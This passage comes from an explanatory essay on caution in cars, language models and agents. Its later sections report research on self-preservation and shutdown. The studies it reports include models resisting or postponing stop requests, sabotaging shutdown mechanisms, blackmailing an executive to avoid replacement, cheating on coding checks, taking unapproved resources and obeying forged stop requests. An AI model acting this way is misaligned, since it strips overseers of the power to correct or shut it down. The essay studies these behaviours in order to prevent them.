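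Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy. For now, the cars stay off freeways. This protects workers but keeps the cars from gaining more experience of freeway closures, much as timid mice learn little about an object they avoid. Unlike the mice, the cars can get that experience elsewhere, because engineers can recreate closures on a test track.

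### How common are these failures?

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. To calculate a failure rate from these 11 incidents, one would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly.

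The reports are also a biased sample. A car that blocks a fire engine attracts attention, but a needless pause on a quiet street may go unnoticed, and a pause that prevents a collision may leave no record. A collection of incidents will therefore tend to make pausing look worse than it is.

To put these cases in proportion, Rivers cites Waymo's figure that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a crash rate does not count delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late because a car stopped safely in its way.

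### When a pause is safe

The table applies the three conditions to the moment in each case when a pause was, or could have been, the response.

| Condition | Cruise, after the impact | Waymo, during the outage | Waymo, at the freeway closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halted body endangers few others | Largely met, since moving was far more dangerous | Not met, since stopped cars blocked emergency vehicles | Doubtful, since a car that stops in fast traffic may be hit |
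| Watching reveals more | Met, once remote staff could see and hear | Mostly not met, since the signals stayed dark and answers came late | Partly met, if the car slows early enough |
| The danger comes from outside | Not met, since the car was on top of the woman | Partly met, since stopped cars added to the danger | Not met for the workers, since the car was the danger |

The freeway column is the least certain, because the cars did not stop and nobody knows what would have happened if they had. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 29 meters every second, so it has to start slowing well before it can reliably interpret the cones. Stopping may still be right on a fast road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which Waymo cars on faster roads might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross.

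Watching also helps only if the agent remembers what it has seen. The Cruise car lost track of a woman whom another car had just hit a few feet away. In a more recent collision, a Waymo had been following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo later recalled the software. An agent that assumes people are gone when it can no longer see them can become less cautious while they are still nearby.

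A designer therefore can't use "stop" as a universal fallback, even within a graded set of responses. The agent needs to estimate the harm it will do by staying where it is, as well as the harm it may do by moving. This is a reason to choose a place to pause in advance, as Frozone's robot does. A car that may need advice about a dark traffic signal should ask before it reaches the intersection, and a warehouse robot should avoid stopping in front of a fire exit.

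A time limit on waiting would have helped during the outage but could have been disastrous for the woman under the Cruise car. The limit should depend on what the agent would do when it expires. If the next action is a slow crossing with a clear view, the car can proceed after a minute or two without an answer. If someone may be trapped underneath, the car should stay still until a person has checked.

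## Language models: fear and caution learned from text

Engineers can program a car's caution directly, as a rule about when to brake. A language model's caution comes mostly from the enormous body of human writing it learns to predict, and from later training. It has no innate fear, since nothing in it responds to danger before training starts, whereas a newly hatched chick already stops running when it hears a loud sound.

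People often write about fear, and a model will better predict what a frightened character does next if it represents how fear affects people. Training on human writing could therefore produce something that works like fear without anyone designing it. A model's own words are poor evidence of this. GPT-4o, for example, described itself as cautious but went straight into the predator's arena. A model's internal activity is better evidence.

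### From stories to a fear vector

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The stories leave out the word and its direct synonyms, and those about fear mention shallow breathing and shaking hands instead.

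They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions:

$$v_{\text{afraid}} = \bar{h}_{\text{afraid}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}$$

The result is a vector, the direction in which the fear stories differ from the rest. If the activity were only two numbers, and the fear stories averaged (5, 2) against (3, 2) overall, the vector would be (2, 0). A new text with a high first number would register as fearful. The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral conversations.

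These vectors seem to come mainly from human writing. Later training to make the model an assistant raised the average activity of the "afraid" vector only about a quarter as much as that of the "brooding" vector, and slightly lowered that of the "vigilant" vector.

### A dose that changes one number

The researchers tested whether the vectors respond to meaning by writing prompts that differed only in a quantity. In one, a user says they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

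In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and wants more. The dose made no clear difference early in the model's processing, but later the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose. Since the user was cheerful either way, the vector was tracking the danger rather than the user's mood.

The response to 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol seems to reflect an estimate of harm more than novelty. Medical writing often covers Tylenol overdoses, so the dose is dangerous but familiar. A test of novelty would use an invented drug with no record of safe or harmful doses. The study's closest parallel to a mismatch signal was a spike in "surprised" when a user asked for a review of an attached contract and the model found no attachment.

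### Steering toward fear, calm and desperation

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behavior by adding them to the model's activity or subtracting them from it, which they call steering. Researchers give drugs to rats for the same purpose, to see whether changing the animal's internal state changes its behavior.

Researchers first tested the model's preferences by having it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. They used these choices to score each activity, and the scores ranged from about 520 to 2,890. Steering the model with "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

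The researchers then tested for misconduct. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They used an early, unreleased version of the model because the final one was too likely to recognize the test. Without steering, the early version chose blackmail 22 percent of the time. In another test, the model had seven programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, but it could cheat by writing code that passed the checks without doing the job.

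The table gives blackmail rates for steering at 5 percent of the usual size of the model's activity, and approximate cheating rates for steering at 10 percent.

| Vector | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Blackmail 72%, cheating 70% | Blackmail 0%, cheating 5% |
| Calm | Blackmail 0%, cheating 10%, more agreement with users' doubtful claims | Blackmail 66%, cheating 65%, harsher replies |
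| Nervous | Hesitant, repetitive wording in reply to a greeting | More blackmail, with fewer moral reservations |
| Afraid | Harsher replies, and a plea for help in reply to a greeting | A more positive tone from a threatened character in a story |

The result for "nervous" comes closest to a loss of caution. Anthropic compares it to removing the model's hesitation, and it resembles the finding that rats became bolder on anti-anxiety drugs. But the researchers counted cases of blackmail, so they showed that the model became more willing to do harm. They did not measure whether it paused, checked or asked questions less often before acting.

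The result for "calm" also makes the comparison with anti-anxiety drugs less convincing. Adding calm eliminated blackmail in this scenario, while subtracting nervousness made it more common, so calm and nervousness aren't opposite ends of a single scale that a designer could use to adjust a model's caution.

Steering with "afraid" mostly made the model's tone harsher, which doesn't necessarily make an agent more careful. In some programming tasks, steering with "desperate" instead increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed. An operator who read only that reasoning could have missed the cheating.

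The best sign of something like risk assessment came from the model's training records. The "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors were active while the model repeatedly checked its answers. In a similar case involving "hysterical", the model announced a final answer of 22 words and then looked again. These are correlations, so the vectors may not have caused the checking. Checking that continues after the answer is settled also resembles caution that has failed to subside.

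### How this differs from an animal's fear

The table compares the "afraid" vector with a mouse's caution around a new toy block.

| | Mouse at the block | "Afraid" vector |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An unfamiliar object that might be dangerous | Text that describes or implies danger, familiar or not |
| Whom the danger threatens | The mouse | The user, a fictional character or the assistant |
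| How long it lasts | Across visits, until safe contact reduces it | Mainly while it is relevant to the text at hand |
| Whether it halts action | The mouse pauses and retreats | Not established |

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting emotional state. They trained a detector on dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. The detector picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers did not accept it as evidence of a lasting state.

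A frightened mouse stays wary without having to retrieve any information. A language model may not need such a lasting state, because it can access earlier text. A warning at the start of a task can still affect what the model does later if it uses the warning at the right moment.

The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence the model's behavior much as emotions influence people's. They draw no conclusion about whether the model feels anything.

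For safety, it matters more whom the danger threatens. In the Tylenol example, "afraid" activity responded to a danger to the user, as a designer would want. In the blackmail scenario, the threat was to the assistant itself, and more "desperate" activity made it more likely to harm someone else. Strengthening learned emotions could therefore increase self-protection as well as concern for others.

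The researchers suggest monitoring the vectors instead, so that a spike in the "desperate" vector prompts a human review. The threshold would need to be chosen carefully, because this vector also became active when a coding session was using up its text allowance. The researchers also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions could teach it to conceal them.

### Caution by written instruction

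Developers can also describe the caution they want in words. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should err on the side of caution and limit irreversible harm when its user's goals are unclear. If the user may have made a mistake, or the source of an instruction is uncertain, the model should lean toward asking before it does anything with serious consequences. For example, a model asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead.

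Animals are usually cautious to protect themselves. These rules separate caution from that motive, since OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue self-preservation as a goal. The company recognizes that asking for confirmation too often is also a risk. Users who have to confirm every trivial action may get used to approving everything and stop looking for mistakes.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that a model with reason to depart from what its users or operators want should choose the most cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, over drastic action of its own. It should preferably object before starting, as a surgeon should, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one completed or never begun. Objecting early avoids some of the trouble driverless cars had when they stopped in the wrong place.

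Anthropic bases this caution on the model's limits rather than on fear. A model often lacks context, can't always check what people tell it, and someone may be trying to trick it into intervening. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules in unfamiliar situations because judgment can adapt, though it accepts that judgment is less predictable. It keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be especially severe.

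Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to create training examples and to rank the model's responses.

### Do agents stop and ask?

The closest tests of these instructions use unclear requests rather than unfamiliar surroundings. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. The requests left out information, and the models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

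The models also asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. Any of the actions they took before asking could have been hard to undo.

These figures don't directly measure how often the models disobeyed. OpenAI allows a model to make a safe guess and state its assumptions, so a model may comply without asking a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out before the 2026 constitution, so its result can't show whether the constitution works. Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may ask questions more or less often.

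A model can also succeed without being careful. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents used first-person images and a website to select the item a user wanted. Reviewers examined the successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. A model listed as Terra succeeded 23 times, but in 20 of those runs it chose an item while at least two still fitted the request. Gemini did the same in 18 of its 21 successes. A benchmark that scored only the final choice would have counted these guesses as successes.

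*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a method for training agents to favor the questions expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Suppose a request to delete "the old folder" is equally likely to mean any of four folders, one of which holds the only backups. Asking whether the user means one of two particular folders yields 1 bit of information, while asking whether they mean the backup folder yields 0.81 bits on average. An agent that only maximized information would ask the first question, although the second does more to prevent serious harm.

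Another approach is to have the agent rate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents report uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 with every action. A designer could make a high score trigger a pause, but would first have to check that the scores rise when the agent is more likely to be wrong.

Developers have some evidence that training improves compliance. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and reports that a model trained to remember them stayed within them for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to check, so this safeguard doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake.

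None of these tests varies how familiar the agent's surroundings are. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) suggests a way to do so. It replaced the task description with "xxxx" at 400 decision points and left everything else unchanged. The agent could then act or ask a question. A test of novelty could instead keep the task clear, replace a familiar tool with one the agent has never encountered, and count the checks and questions before its first irreversible action.

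## Self-preservation: shutdown tests and the case against a survival drive

An agent that asks before it takes an irreversible step gives people a chance to stop it, but that helps only if the agent stops when told to. Animal caution is a poor precedent here, because it evolved to protect the animal and its genes. An agent built with the same motive could treat the people who can switch it off as a danger.

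Leaving out a survival drive helps, but an agent that places no value on its own survival can still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

### When avoiding shutdown pays

Suppose an agent faces a 5 percent chance of shutdown before it finishes its task, and can rule this out by some evasive step at a cost of 1. Let p be the chance of shutdown, V the value that a shutdown would destroy, K an extra penalty that the agent attaches to its own termination, and c the cost of evading. Evading pays when

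$$p(V + K) > c$$

| Value of the task (V) | Penalty for termination (K) | Expected loss avoided | Cost of evading | Does evading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 30 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |

In the first row, the designer has copied the animal's motive, and the agent evades shutdown even though its task is minor. Removing the penalty fixes that case, but once the task is worth more than 20, the agent evades shutdown again because it can't finish the task while off. This is instrumental self-preservation, in which the agent protects itself only as a means to something else. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer describes a common concern that many objectives would create this incentive.

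The second row is safe only because evading is hard. If a more capable agent lost only 0.2 by evading, it would evade even for the task worth 10. Saving work reduces the incentive to evade. If another agent could pick up the task worth 30 and recover 80 percent of its value, a shutdown would destroy only 6, and evading would avoid an expected loss of 0.3.

### Stop requests in the middle of a task

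Language models don't necessarily weigh gains and losses like this, so researchers have to test what they do. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and observed how a model responded. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' work with coding agents. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

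Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 1.4 percent on SWE-chat and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in every setting.

The researchers had another model classify the reasons agents gave for not shutting down. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was that the request looked suspicious (39 percent of failures). On SWE-chat, it was that the task came first (26 percent). Other agents said their work was nearly ready to submit. In one test, a model called Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Some agents treated the request as a deadline. When Kimi received a notice that it had used 95 percent of its text allowance and must stop, it wrote,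 "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

None of the named categories concerns the agent's own survival. This is only weak evidence against a survival motive, because about half of the failures on SWE-bench had no stated reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

In all three settings, models resisted least when told that the team had cancelled the task. Instrumental self-preservation predicts this, because V is then zero. The cancellation notice may also have been less threatening because it didn't mention terminating the agent. But the plainest request, "Stop now, please", didn't mention termination either, and it met the most resistance on SWE-chat, nearly all of it from Qwen.

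Non-compliance also varied with timing, but in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3 percent near the start of a recording to 1.2 percent near the end, when more agents said they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent over the recordings, mostly because the model became less suspicious of the request.

### Doubts about who is asking

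An agent may be right to doubt a stop request, because if it obeyed every one, anyone who could insert text into a file it reads could halt it. Biyani and colleagues tested this by removing the signature check and the instructions that identified a trusted operator. They also hid forged stop requests in data that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where the correct response was to ignore them.

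| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

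Without a way to verify requests, the models that stopped most readily were mostly the easiest to fool with forged ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly every forgery but also 23 percent of the requests it should have obeyed. With the signature check, it ignored none of the requests it should have obeyed. A designer who wants an agent to be wary of strangers and still obey its operators therefore has to give it a reliable way to tell them apart.

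Verification doesn't remove all resistance. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of failures came after the agent had learned the signature was valid. Some of these may be slips, since in nearly a fifth of all SWE-chat failures the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

The tests also leave out the kind of resistance that would be hardest to notice, since an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a stop request would count as fully compliant. And because the recordings supplied the agents' goals, the results don't show how far a model would go for a goal it had acquired in training.

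### Sabotage and blackmail

Earlier experiments found much higher rates. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports that the experiments covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their task, at rates of up to 97 percent, even when explicitly told not to interfere.

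Those models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they couldn't follow both. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis that attributes much of the sabotage to unclear instructions and sensitivity to wording. The result is therefore poor evidence of a survival drive, but it isn't reassuring, because people often give unclear instructions.

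Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on routine computing jobs that each had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, the agent had to finish its analyses before its virtual machine went out of service. It could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from a different team without approval.

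Across all seven jobs, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. Agents that break rules mainly to finish a task would behave this way. The 5.1 percent does not measure forbidden self-preservation, because many of the shortcuts had nothing to do with shutdown, and the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions of each job.

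The best-known blackmail figure comes from a more extreme scenario, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated workplaces. Each model learned that it would soon be shut down and found compromising personal information about the person responsible. According to Mao, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs when the researchers left it no ethical way to prevent the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers built such scenarios to provoke rare behavior and that Anthropic had not seen this blackmail in practice. It concludes that none of the tests shows a survival drive like an animal's.

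In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. This explanation involves neither fear nor calculation. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations, so it taught the model little about how to behave as an agent with tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude.

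Experimental results support this account. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also included its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent. A model that follows a script can still do real damage, but unlike a frightened mouse, it may behave better after training on better stories and ethical reasoning.

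Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of this work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the test. But a perfect score on one test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero after training on similar scenarios, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training scenarios.

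### A bias toward the model in place

The best evidence for something more self-centered comes from a test in which no task is at stake. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor, so an impartial judge would give the same answer both times.

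Most of the models favored their assigned role over the merits in more than 40 percent of the 1,000 scenarios. They made up costs of switching when assigned the role of the current system and dismissed those costs when assigned the role of its successor. A general preference for the status quo can't explain this, because it would favor the current system in both roles. The models may have taken the role as a cue to argue for that side, but the bias persisted even when keeping the old system was a security risk. It weakened when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the current system.

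Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the danger. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting behavior in real use.

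### Training a model to value its own continuation

Researchers can train a model to value its own continuation, whether or not it does so by default. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for which they wrote three sets of training answers. The strongest set gave the model first-person reasons to keep running, such as that a shutdown would erase what it knew about its users. The weakest set still recommended keeping the model but gave only ordinary practical reasons.

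The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, none of which had appeared in training. Another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The models with the first-person reasons scored highest. In one conversation, one of these models was running a university help desk during a change of account systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available. It scored 8, although it neither refused the request nor deceived anyone.

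Self-preserving attitudes can also appear without direct training. *Consciousness Cluster* describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 600 examples to say that it was conscious and had feelings. The examples didn't include sadness about shutdown, but the trained model sometimes expressed it. It also asked for more autonomy and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. The model remained helpful, though, and the researchers saw no sabotage. Most of the experiment measured what the model said, which can show an attitude toward shutdown but not an attempt to prevent it.

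Developers may not notice when they are teaching such attitudes. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) created ordinary-looking training sets with hidden effects such as resistance to shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of them predicted an effect correctly only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

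### The case for agents with something to lose

Some researchers want to give artificial agents a survival motive on purpose. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) consider machines for jobs such as elder care and disaster response. They observe that living things cope with drastic changes and look after one another, while machines struggle to do either, and they trace both abilities to vulnerability. A living thing dies unless it maintains homeostasis by keeping conditions such as temperature and energy within livable limits. They propose agents that have to work to keep going, with sensors, motors and decision rules that can wear out or fail permanently.

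Such an agent can't prepare separately for every danger it might meet over a long life, so its best protection is to keep many options open. Researchers call the ability to influence what happens next *empowerment*. To preserve it, an agent needs an accurate model of causes, including how its own body works. This model should transfer to new situations better than habits learned for a single task.

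The agent also learns that some losses are permanent. It can easily put the lid back on a glass jar, but it can't easily undo smashing the jar. The agent should become wary of irreversible gambles, even tempting ones, because it can't learn from a mistake that ends it. Designers want this caution, and here it would come from the agent's own motivation instead of an outside rule it might try to get around.

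Concern for others is supposed to develop from the same motive. Other people and agents can expand or shrink an agent's future options, so an agent that plans far ahead benefits from keeping its partners safe and capable. If it can rely on them enough, it may come to treat their condition as part of its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that people would find it easier to understand and trust a machine that shares their basic predicament. They acknowledge that such a machine might resist shutdown, but they think an agent that is powerful enough to reshape the world and has no stake in it may be more dangerous.

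### Why vulnerability may not produce care

The evidence that vulnerability leads to care is mixed. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more, although its goal didn't include helping. In another, two agents each had to keep themselves going, and an agent that could only observe its partner's condition didn't help. It helped only when the researchers made the partner's condition part of the agent's own drive. Vulnerability was not enough in that case, so a designer would still have to build in concern for others.

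The argument about irreversible losses has a related weakness. Christov-Moore and colleagues define the worst kind of loss from the agent's point of view, as a state in which it can no longer act, and shutdown fits that definition. Smashing someone's jar matters to such an agent only if doing so affects its own future options, and a bystander who can do nothing for the agent might not matter to it at all.

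Bodily needs can also weaken caution at the wrong time. In work that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite with approval, simulated agents explored in varied ways when their energy was high but headed straight for food when it was low. Like the hungry mice, a care robot with a low battery might become less careful, even with a patient in its path.

An agent that cares about others only because it needs them may also stop caring when it no longer does. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an agent with superhuman abilities and even ordinary human self-preservation instincts could be a serious danger. They also expect many harmless-looking goals to produce self-preservation on their own. In the formula, a survival motive adds K to an agent whose V may already give it too much reason to avoid shutdown.

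A machine can protect its hardware without a survival drive. Even if K is zero, a warehouse robot has a good reason not to drive off a loading dock, because a wrecked robot can't deliver anything. Its designer can also have it weigh repair costs, like any other expense, against other expenses and against harm to people.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) suggests tying an AI's survival to humanity's by teaching it that the world may be a simulation whose operator will end it if humanity stops being useful. The proposal is untested and relies on the AI wanting to continue. If the AI stopped believing the story, it would still want to preserve itself but would have no tie to human welfare.

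### Agents indifferent to their own ending

Mao takes the opposite approach and proposes agents that place no value on their own continuation. Mao calls this existential indifference and distinguishes it from corrigibility, which in Mao's account makes a self-preserving system defer to human oversight. The definition compares two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is running:

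$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

U is the value the agent assigns to a state, and G is how far that state achieves the agent's goal. The agent therefore assigns value to running only to the extent that it helps achieve the goal.

In the worked example, this sets K to zero but leaves V unchanged, so an indifferent agent with a task worth 30 would still evade shutdown. Mao accepts that an indifferent agent may keep itself running when doing so serves its goal, and proposes a further constraint to stop it from treating its own existence as something its plans can change. If the constraint worked, it would prevent this evasion, but it might also keep a robot from planning to avoid a flat battery.

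It is also hard to tell whether a system is indifferent to being shut down or only acts that way. Mao worries about a system that talks calmly about its own replacement because training has suppressed its preference for continuing without removing it. Migliarini and colleagues raise the same concern about current safety training, which may teach models to deny such motives. Mao's data can't settle this, because they measure the language of 600 AI-generated texts, not whether a model stops when told to.

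De la Fuente and Conmy studied something closer to behavior in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. This training lowered its rate of misconduct in two scenarios, one of which involved the model copying itself out of its operators' control. But later training on harmless, unrelated material could erase the improvement without reducing the model's abilities, so a developer who wants an agent to be indifferent to its own survival has to test for this after every update.

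A bolder proposal is to give an AI the goal of being turned off. Conitzer discusses when this would be a good idea, and *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends it. Such an agent would never evade shutdown, but it might manipulate people into switching it off. Suppose an agent valued shutdown at 100 and its task at 10. If it did nothing to provoke a shutdown and had a 5 percent chance of one anyway, its expected value would be 14.5. If it did something alarming enough to guarantee a shutdown, it would get 100. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it looks. That may be true if the agent can do little damage before someone reacts, but that is a strong assumption to make about a powerful agent.

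### Changing what caution protects

Designers can instead keep the caution mechanism but have it guard against harm to people or irreversible change rather than the agent's death. Researchers have already given learning agents fear penalties, which shows that a designer can choose which outcomes count as catastrophes.

Bengio and colleagues describe a version in which a separate guardrail system estimates the probability of various harms from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit that people have set. They want the guardrail to be an AI that only predicts and explains, with no goals of its own, so that it has no reason to protect itself or the agent. In the worked example, the agent might propose disabling its off switch to save a task worth 30. If the guardrail counts interference with human control as a harm, it can block the plan however much the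 agent would gain.

This approach removes the survival motive and focuses the agent on the people at risk, but somebody still has to specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues write that it seems impossible to formally define the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behavior without listing every case, and they compare the task to writing laws without loopholes. The designer would still have to decide which permanent changes matter under a seemingly more objective criterion such as "irreversible change", because sending an email and burning a liter of fuel are both irreversible. Failing to act can also have irreversible effects, as when a stalled car delays an ambulance.

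The limit on acceptable risk also raises a question of fairness. A warehouse owner loses money whenever a robot stops, while a passing worker risks injury if it doesn't. An owner who sets the limit alone has a reason to set it too high, so regulators or workers may need a say.

Redirected caution can give an agent a new reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent that monitors hospital patients has a task worth 10 and believes that switching it off would cause the patients an expected harm of 20. If the chance of shutdown is 5 percent, evading it would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × (10 + 20), or 1.5, in exchange for a loss of 1. The agent has no survival drive and resists out of concern for the patients. It might be right about the harm, but the staff may be trying to replace it because it is faulty.

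One answer is to give an agent values so good that it always stops when people want it to. *The Shutdown Problem* argues that this has proved difficult and people would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded, so other ways to make agents accept shutdown are worth looking for.

For agents with an explicit score, a designer could award credit for an authorized stop. If a stop during the task worth 30 also earned 30, the agent would have no reason to evade or provoke it. The credit doesn't have to be exact, but it is safer to set it too low than too high. At 28, evading a stop would gain the agent only 0.1, because it would remove a 5 percent chance of losing 2. At 32, provoking a stop would gain it 1.9, because it would raise the chance of the extra 2 from 5 to 100 percent. If either action took 1 point off the agent's score, only provoking a stop would be worthwhile.

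Language models have no explicit score of this kind once they are in use, so developers must rely on training and on controls outside the model. Some causes of resistance in the shutdown tests have practical remedies. An operator can state that stopping takes priority over the task, sign the shutdown request so that the agent can verify it, and save unfinished work automatically. The off switch should work without the agent's cooperation, and the agent should have no access to it. Tests should then give agents a chance to influence whether anyone sends the request, because an agent that talks its operator out of using the switch doesn't need to disable it.
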